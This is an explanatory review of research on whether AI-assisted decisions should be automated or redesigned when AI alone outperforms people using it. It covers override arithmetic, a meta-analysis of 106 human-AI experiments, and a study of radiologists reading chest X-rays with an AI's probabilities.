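# Whether to automate or redesign assistance when AI alone outperforms people using it

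## What it means for AI alone to beat a person using it

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's output and then makes the decision. For example, a radiologist sees a program's estimate that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, or a child-welfare screener sees a risk score, and each then decides what to do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the clinical AI tools approved in the United States typically play this supporting role. In many experiments, people using the AI have scored lower than the AI did with nobody reviewing its answers, even though the usual argument for this arrangement is that two sources of judgment should do better than one.

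In one such study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases based on real patients. All of the physicians could use their usual reference tools, and half could also consult GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

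Some people conclude from results like this that the person should leave the task, since a physician's participation lowers the score from 92 to 76. Others conclude that the collaboration was badly designed. Goh and colleagues warned against reading their trial as a case for diagnosis without physicians, and suggested training physicians to question the model. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, started from this gap and tested a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes the shortfall as "typical" of assisted decisions and infers that the interaction could be improved. Both conclusions start from the same scores, so the scores alone cannot settle which is right.

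### Three scores on the same cases

To inform this dispute, a study needs to score three things: the unassisted reader, who decides without seeing the AI's output; the assisted reader, who sees the output before deciding; and AI alone, where the output becomes the decision. ("Alone" refers to the decision. In the GPT-4 trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the cases.) *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success: augmentation, in which the assisted reader beats the unassisted reader, and synergy, in which the assisted reader also beats AI alone.

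People using an AI can do better than they would alone, which is called augmentation, and still do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. A study that left out the AI's own score would have reported a 14-point success. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. This is synergy, because people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI, but the experiment did not test this.

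The percentage of correct answers doesn't show which kind of error a reader makes. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, such as patients who have the disease, that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the reader clears. Many AI systems give each case a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often cases turn out positive, so that 70% of the cases it rates at 70% are positive. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters when a person uses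 the system, because scores that overstate certainty will discourage that person from correcting its errors.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and a person using it overrides its answer in 12 of the 100. Because each case has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an AI error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If 4 overrides correct errors and 8 introduce them, the person using the AI gets 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 cases right.

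| What the reader does | Errors rescued | Correct answers spoiled | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides (same result as full automation) | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 12 times, as above | 4 | 8 | 86 |
| Makes half as many bad overrides | 4 | 4 | 90 |
| Makes only the good overrides | 4 | 0 | 94 |

Halving the eight bad overrides would be a good result for a training course or a new display, but it would only match full automation, in which AI alone decides every case. The reader would have to avoid all eight to reach 94.

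The general rule follows directly. If a reader overrides *n* times and a share *p* of those overrides is right, the team's score changes by *np* − *n*(1 − *p*), which equals *n*(2*p* − 1). That is positive only when *p* is greater than one half. When both kinds of error cost the same, then, more than half of all overrides must be right before the reader improves on the AI. Here a third are. (In tasks with more than two answers a reader can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes nothing. Rescues must still outnumber spoiled answers.)

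A reader who is right in one of every three overrides still has some ability to spot errors. Someone who overrode the AI on 12 cases at random would be right on about 10% of them, since the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and would lower the team's accuracy to about 80%. The reader's doubts pick out cases where the AI is more than three times as likely as usual to be wrong. But acting on those doubts still lowers accuracy, because the AI is right in two-thirds of those cases. As the AI improves, the reader has to be better at spotting its errors to break even. The reader must find them at 1.25 times the chance rate if the AI is right 60% of the time, and at 25 times the chance rate if it is right 98% of the time.

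A redesign can therefore seem to work when it has only made the reader override the AI less often. If the same reader overrides it only 3 times, and is still right on one in three, the team scores 89 even though the reader's judgment is no better. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, following the AI more blindly raises expected accuracy. Gains from overriding less can approach the AI's 90 but never pass it.

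*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of improvement by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who chooses, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. Part of any gap comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases. The example can be split roughly the same way. With 12 overrides, the best conceivable reader would catch all ten AI errors, spoil two correct answers and score 98. So of the 14 points between the team's 86 and a perfect 100, overriding too often accounts for 2, which a warning to "trust the AI more" addresses, and choosing the wrong cases accounts for the other 12.

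The break-even point changes when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is *k* times as bad. If the reader changes the AI's "no" to "yes", a right override prevents a miss and a wrong one adds a false alarm, so overriding helps on average when *p*, the probability that the override is right, exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If the reader changes a "yes" to "no", a right override prevents a false alarm and a wrong one adds a miss, so *p* must exceed *k*/(1 + *k*). Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' treatment recommendations that they regarded a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. With *k* at about 2, the two thresholds are about one third and two thirds.

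In the example, the team is 86% correct whichever way the 12 overrides went, but when misses count double, its comparison with the AI depends on their direction. If all 12 turned a "no" into a "yes", the 4 misses averted offset the 8 false alarms added, and the team ties with the AI. If all 12 turned a "yes" into a "no", the reader removed 4 false alarms but added 8 misses, and the team does worse. For a fair comparison, the AI's cut-off should also reflect the double weight on misses. A calibrated AI should then say "yes" at any probability above one third, and lowering its cut-off from one half may provide some of the benefit that seemed to come from the reader.

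### The ideal reader

The expectation that an assisted reader should at least match the AI has a mathematical basis. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, a result that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated decades earlier (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

The proof is short. Before seeing the AI's output, an ideal reader has some best decision available. Whatever the output turns out to be, the reader can stay with that decision or switch to one that now looks better. Choosing the best decision separately for each possible output cannot do worse, on average, than making one decision regardless. In symbols, where *a* is the AI's output, *d* a decision and *U* the value of the result:

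Σ P(*a*) · max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*) | *a*] ≥ max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*)]

The guarantee holds on average only. A wrong output will sometimes mislead even an ideal reader.

The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged, with the AI's answer as the starting point and the person's knowledge as the extra evidence. A reader who is free to copy the AI every time does no worse, on average, by also knowing something about the patient. An ideal assisted reader therefore does at least as well as both the unassisted reader and AI alone. When a real team does worse than the AI, some condition of the proof has failed. The reader may have misjudged how reliable the AI was, or how much its evidence overlapped with their own. There may also have been a cost of learning, which, on the standard view summarized in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, explains apparent exceptions to the rule. Attention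 is one such cost. In the experiment behind *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, for instance, radiologists engaged less with the clinical history once an AI prediction was on the screen. The reader and the researcher may also have wanted different things. A physician who is especially worried about missing a disease will make decisions that count as errors on a scale that weights all mistakes equally.

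None of these failures implies that the person had nothing to add. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, put the point as an equation. For several common measures of error, the benefit of showing someone an AI's output equals the value of what the AI adds to that person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. Starting from the AI's side instead gives the comparison at issue here:

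assisted reader's gain over AI alone = value of what the person adds to the AI − penalty for misuse

An experiment that compares an assisted reader with AI alone measures only the net difference between them. If the assisted reader scores 4 points lower, the person could be adding nothing and wasting 4 points, or could be capable of adding 10 but wasting 14. Automating the task recovers the 4 points in both cases, but in the second it also gives up the 10 points that a better design might have gained.

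A person can add a lot even when they are no more accurate than the AI. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, with a physician and an AI who each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is just 6.5%, because false alarms far outnumber true cases when a disease is this rare. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But two readers of the same X-ray tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag is much weaker evidence, and a physician who treats it as separate confirmation ends up overconfident, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

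### What would favour each remedy

Redesign can help most where people have a lot of contextual information, meaning knowledge of the case that the AI lacks. Researchers can estimate this without improving anyone's overrides, by collecting unassisted judgments and measuring how much they help to predict the right answer once the AI's output is known. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines this quantity formally. When Agarwal and colleagues statistically combined radiologists' judgments with an AI's predictions, the AUC was 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone, so the radiologists' extra knowledge offered a modest gain. Such an advantage doesn't last forever. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap between human and machine knowledge to stay roughly constant while an AI draws on the same sources, and to change when it gains access to new ones. Part of the radiologists'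 advantage was the patient's clinical history, which a later system might receive as input.

Contextual information is of little use if people override the AI in the wrong cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff followed a risk tool less often when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. These findings can both be true, since the reader in the worked example also follows the AI less often when it is wrong, yet still lowers the team's performance by four points. To justify keeping the reader in that role, more than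 half of their overrides must be right, which is a stricter test than finding errors at a better-than-chance rate.

A redesign can also remove the step in which a person decides whether to override the AI. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judged each case independently, and a second person decided when the two disagreed. Across ten datasets, this method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, largely because people seldom changed their minds when the AI correctly disagreed with them.

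Human time also costs money. Agarwal and colleagues put a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient and treat each additional AI prediction as free. At that price, having a reader review all 100 cases in the worked example costs $1,000. Even if the reader makes only the four good overrides, each corrected error costs $250, which is cheap for a missed cancer but expensive for a misfiled form. Cost can justify leaving out even an ideal reader. For one chest finding, the same researchers estimate that the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs $10,000, the AI should still decide 21% of cases, because an ideal reader would only agree with it on those. This supports selective automation, in which AI alone decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest, even if nobody ever makes a bad override.

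## What 106 experiments show about combining people and AI

Whether people's overrides are right often enough to improve on the AI has to be tested, and single experiments can give different answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of many in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only peer-reviewed ones that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the combination. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

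The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.2 is a gap of 2 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

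On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That is 2.3 points in the example. Together they scored 0.64 higher than the person alone, but that figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report bigger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers found no such pattern in the 0.23 shortfall.

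Results varied widely around these averages. The combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) from decision tasks scored on accuracy.

| Comparisons | Number | *g* against the better of person and AI (95% interval) | *g* against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
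| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
| AI's output explained | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |
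| Subtasks divided in advance | 4 | 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87) | 0.16 |

### When the AI is better alone

The dispute over automation is about tasks where the AI does better than the person, which made up 249 of the 370 comparisons. On these tasks, the person and AI together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. On tasks where the person did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46.

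People also gained most from the AI in the tasks where it was better than they were. A hospital that only compared its physicians with and without a tool would therefore tend to see the largest improvements in tasks where the tool alone would have done even better. The clinical reference service epocrates summarizes an argument for letting AI practise medicine without physicians, in which the 106 experiments are cited as evidence that collaboration makes results worse when the model is better than the person. In those cases, collaboration did produce worse results than the AI alone, but considerably better results than the person alone.

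Over all 370 comparisons, the combination scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the experiments don't show that combinations generally lose to AI. The shortfall of 0.23 comes from comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher on each task. Someone deciding whether to automate a new task doesn't yet know which that will be. On these figures, automating every task would have done no better on average than the combinations, and possibly worse. The meta-analysis supports automation only where someone has already measured the person and the AI separately and found the AI ahead.

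Ángel Cabrera and colleagues ran the fake-review and bird experiments described earlier. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. Participants using it were right on 69% of reviews, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If they overrode the AI on 20 of those reviews, for instance, 8 overrides were right and 12 were wrong. Participants were right on 90% of birds, so for every 100 birds they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. The AI made only 27 errors per 100 birds, so participants corrected at least 63% of them.

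For the hotel-review task and its participants, automation looks like a better remedy than redesign. If a team always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, and their errors were independent, it would score about 88%, 15 points above the AI alone. But the participants were right only 55% of the time on their own, and replacing their answers with coin tosses would still give the team 86.5%. Almost all of the apparent room for improvement therefore comes from assuming that the team always chooses correctly between the two answers, and very little comes from what the participants knew about hotel reviews.

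### Deciding, creating and explaining

Most of the experiments asked people to make a decision, either by choosing among fixed options or by giving a number. In these tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In the few experiments that asked people to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain can't be statistically distinguished from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in while the person supplies the idea. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

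The losses also varied by type of decision. They were large for yes-or-no answers (−0.53) and numerical ones (−0.81), while tasks with several categories showed no clear loss or gain (0.11). Many decisions that people propose to automate, such as whether a scan shows a disease, are yes-or-no.

Much of the research on improving these decisions has focused on explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence. Neither made a statistically significant difference to the shortfall, which was almost the same with explanations as without them. It was smaller when people could see the AI's confidence (0.12 against 0.29), but those experiments differed from the rest in many other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the display. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that researchers give less attention to both features and more to how people and AI divide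 the work.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason why explanations achieved so little: participants rarely found out whether their answers were right. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Participants were given the correct answers in only 10 of the 74. The combination fell short by 0.31 when people received explanations without feedback, but came out ahead by 0.30 when they received both.

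That positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies that provided it. Berger and colleagues also caution that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback. This limits how much feedback can help in medicine, where a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, or never find out.

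### What the average implies for automation

Vaccaro and colleagues write that, on the measures studied, a person alone or an AI alone would have outperformed the combinations. They do not conclude that people should stop working with AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called that the wrong lesson and argued for redesigning the whole process. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro said that leaving some tasks solely to people and others solely to AI can be beneficial.

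The case for redesign is that the average covers only the designs tested, which were very alike, so other designs could do better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the subtasks between person and AI in advance.

In one of the three, physical therapists looked at an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features before it made the assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, a model learned both to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images for which its confidence was higher in its own answer than in the person's, and passed on the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the person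 alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited versions scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts at 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

In both successful experiments the AI was better than the person alone, a situation in which combinations usually did worse than the AI alone. Neither design had a person review the AI's answer and decide whether to override it. In the image classification experiment, the AI decided some images with no person involved, so the result supports partial automation as much as collaboration. Two successes are limited evidence, however. The pooled estimate for all three experiments is 0.22, with an interval that runs from a substantial loss to a large gain.

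The meta-analysis also can't show how much contextual information helps, because the researchers did not record whether people knew anything about a case that the AI didn't. In the review and bird experiments, people and the AI worked from the same text or picture. In 164 of the 370 comparisons, the participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. A physician who has examined the patient may have much more to add than they did.

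A referee also objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that either the person or the AI is usually well ahead on average performance, so a combination will seldom beat the better of the two. The referee argued that the reason to keep people in high-stakes work is to catch rare errors, since even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. After the editor asked the authors to address this, they added a passage accepting that people may be worth including if they reduce rare but very damaging errors, even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

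This is a good reason not to automate based on average accuracy alone, but only if people catch the costly errors, and the pooled scores don't measure whether they do. A person who introduces more errors than they correct could still be preventing the costly ones, or could be causing some of them.

### Clinical reviews and newer models

The 2024 meta-analysis covered few systems like today's chatbots. Its experiments used deep-learning models, simpler statistical models, and "Wizard of Oz" systems, in which researchers simulate an AI. The shortfall was large for the simpler models (−0.59) and about zero for deep learning (−0.02). Results also improved over time, from a shortfall in papers from 2020 (−0.56) to a slight gain in those from 2023 (0.11).

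The other comparisons suggest that trend arose because later experiments tended to use AIs that were weaker relative to the people they were helping, although better collaboration could also explain it. Between 2020 and 2023, the combination's lead over people alone changed little, while its result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, apparently describing the same review, calls that outcome rare. This doesn't show that the combination had no advantage over AI alone, because it could have outperformed the AI and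 still done worse than the clinician. Liu and colleagues also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence.

A broader survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025. Most reported benefits for teams of people and AI, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

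There is much less clinical evidence on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. In the two that measured combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, clinicians with a model did about 5 percentage points better than clinicians without one. In a new setting, the researchers would expect a result between 32 points worse and 41 points better. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently outperform it.

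Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the results, and checked samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People using generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. But only 171 of the comparisons included a score for the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 once the researchers left out experiments with unusual results. More capable models had not closed the gap, but most of the experiments probably used models older than the best of 2026 because the papers had to be peer reviewed.

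*AutoAnalysis* also gives some support to dividing the work. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, people and AI together performed better in experiments where they handled different parts of a task than in experiments without such a division. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, a pattern not found in the 2024 data.

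Some of the most encouraging recent studies use "synergy" to mean augmentation. A referee of the 2024 paper had objected to a similar usage, arguing that Google and Word also make people better at their work. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people did 16 to 24 percentage points better with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B than they did alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which is more relevant to automation. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. Working with an AI may therefore help people get past its errors in a way that receiving its advice does not, although other differences between the two datasets could explain the result.

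## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI

The 106 pooled experiments could not show how much people knew about a case that the AI didn't, or how they combined that knowledge with the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues measured both in a study of professional radiologists reading chest X-rays (first published in July 2023, revised in August 2026).

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used 324 past patient records from Stanford's hospital system. Each held a chest X-ray and a clinical history, which included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes said only "Trauma", while others described symptoms and suspicions in detail. The history can change what an image means. A white patch on the lung probably shows pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without a cough.

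The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each finding on a list.

The 227 radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's history, the image with the AI's probabilities, and the image with both. For each finding, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and the rest for Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. Before starting, they studied the AI's accuracy figures and its output on 50 example X-rays, and had to pass a short test on how it worked. Some could earn $120 for accuracy, but this bonus made no significant difference.

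A radiologist who reads the same patient's X-ray with and without AI may remember the first reading, which makes the two readings hard to compare. The researchers therefore ran three versions of the experiment, each with different weaknesses.

| Version | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient twice |
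| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it | A second look may change the answer even without AI |

Radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The two-week gaps in version 2 therefore seem to have kept earlier AI predictions from affecting later readings.

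Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used expert opinion as the standard. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, read all 324 cases with the patients' histories. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with those experts. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (whitened areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

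### What the history and the AI changed

The AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Replacing a radiologist with the AI would therefore usually have improved accuracy, but would have lowered it if the radiologist was among roughly the best fifth. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' judgments gave an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists.

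The researchers measured the effect of each kind of information using the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict. If a radiologist says 30% and the experts say the finding is present, the distance is 0.7. The average was 0.226 when radiologists had only the image. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 4.0%, so the history gave radiologists useful information that the AI lacked.

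On average, adding the AI's probabilities did not reduce the distance. Radiologists did take them into account, since their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer per patient.

AI assistance helped in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects cancelled out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability for a finding did better when it was below 20%, a confident prediction that the finding was absent, and worse when the prediction was uncertain. Assistance also helped radiologists who had been uncertain without it, and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that the finding was absent. A reader who combined the evidence correctly would, on average, do at least as well with assistance as without it at every level of the AI's probability. The losses therefore show that the radiologists were combining the evidence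 wrongly.

### Underweighting the AI and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the evidence with an equation about odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If an AI score is four times as common among patients with a finding as among patients without it, the score multiplies the odds by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

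log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

An ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. A reader with *b* smaller than *d* gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment (automation neglect), and a reader with *b* larger than *d* gives it too much (automation bias).

The researchers estimated the weights as *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 from 11,420 pairs of judgments, each made by one radiologist on the same patient with and without AI. A *b* of 0.26 means that AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Because *d* is below 1, radiologists also discount their own judgment slightly, so one who said 10% without AI would say about 13% after seeing an AI score that carried no information.

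The equation also includes the strength of the AI's evidence, and radiologists made a different mistake in judging it. An ideal reader counts only what the AI adds to their own reading of the X-ray, but the radiologists behaved as if its score were entirely separate evidence, so they double counted the information the two shared. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, which includes the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example.

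Suppose one patient in five has a finding, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The AI then gives the X-ray a high score, which is also four times as common in patients with the finding.

If the score came from something unrelated to the shadow, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI gives a high score to every X-ray with that shadow and to no others, the score adds no information once the radiologist has seen the shadow. The right answer is then still 50%, because raising it to 80% would count the shadow twice.

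Double counting can also move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI detects more than the shadow, and that across all patients a middling score is twice as common in those with the finding as in those without it. A radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence moves from 50% to 67%. But the AI usually gives a high score when a shadow this clear is the finding, so a middling score is a reason for doubt. If middling scores are half as common in patients with both the shadow and the finding as in those with only the shadow, the right answer is 33%. The experiment showed this pattern when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, but an ideal reader would have lowered them.

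Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting. With *b* at 0.26, a high score multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 4, so the radiologist who saw the shadow moves from 50% to 59%. If the new information in the score justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5, the correct estimate is 60%, and the two mistakes almost cancel. A training course that persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI fully, but didn't explain the overlap, would raise the estimate to 80%, much further from the correct one.

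Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, find the same trade-off in a mathematical model. A more capable AI can make a reader who double-counts shared evidence less accurate if enough of the AI's evidence duplicates the reader's. This can happen once the overlap exceeds half of the AI's evidence for a reader who gives the AI full weight, or 87% for a reader who gives it a weight of 0.26. Kong and colleagues also studied 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot, where the overlap was fairly small. They gave the AI about 0.29 of the ideal weight, and correcting the weight alone would have added about 2.6 percentage points to their accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with a weaker model. Encouraging more trust is therefore safer when a person and an AI have different evidence than when they are looking at the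 same image.

### Why only double counting explains the harm

Automation neglect can waste an AI's help, but it can't make the help harmful on average if the reader gives their own evidence its proper weight (*d* = 1), because the reader always adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

For example, suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up when the probability is above one third, and initially puts it at 20%. The AI's evidence, after allowing for overlap, should multiply the odds by 10. An ideal reader would move to 71% and recommend follow-up. A radiologist with *b* at 0.26 reaches only 31% and still doesn't recommend it. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 20, the radiologist reaches 35% and recommends follow-up, as an ideal reader would. Whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, the new decision matches the ideal reader's.

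The estimate of *d* was 0.88, so the proof holds only approximately. A radiologist who discounts their own judgment that much would raise a probability estimate of 32% to 34%, crossing the threshold with no new evidence. This matters only for cases close to the threshold, whereas double counting can do harm in a much wider range of cases because it can make a reader adjust their estimate too far or in the wrong direction.

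To test which mistakes radiologists made, the researchers compared a version of the equation with double counting against two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. The double-counting version fitted the data far better. The researchers then simulated radiologists who only underweighted the AI, and these improved whatever probability the AI gave. Only simulated radiologists who both underweighted the AI and double counted did worse when the AI was uncertain, as the real radiologists had.

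The researchers also sorted the readings by how double counting would affect them. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI assistance brought radiologists closer to the experts.

| Effect of treating the AI's score as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change with AI, observed | Change with AI, ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
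| Moves the right way, but further than an ideal reader | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, which is why assistance seemed to do nothing on average. The same sum for an ideal reader is about −0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' average distance from the experts. Only part of that gain would come from better use of the AI, because the ideal reader in this calculation also corrects probabilities that were generally too high or too low.

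### Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and AI

The researchers next asked who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. A rule looks at the AI's probability and then assigns the case to the AI alone, to an unassisted radiologist or to an assisted one. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of a miss × expected errors, counted in misses + cost of the radiologist's time

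A false alarm again counts half as much as a miss. The radiologist costs $10 per patient with or without AI, because assisted readings weren't faster.

For airspace opacity, the best rule assigns almost every case to the AI when a miss does little harm. As the harm from a miss rises, the rule assigns more cases to radiologists, up to 51%, and they read most of those without seeing the AI's probability. The AI still reads the other 49%, even when radiologists' time hardly matters, because it makes fewer serious errors on them. Compared with having unassisted radiologists read every case, the most accurate rule reduces errors and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

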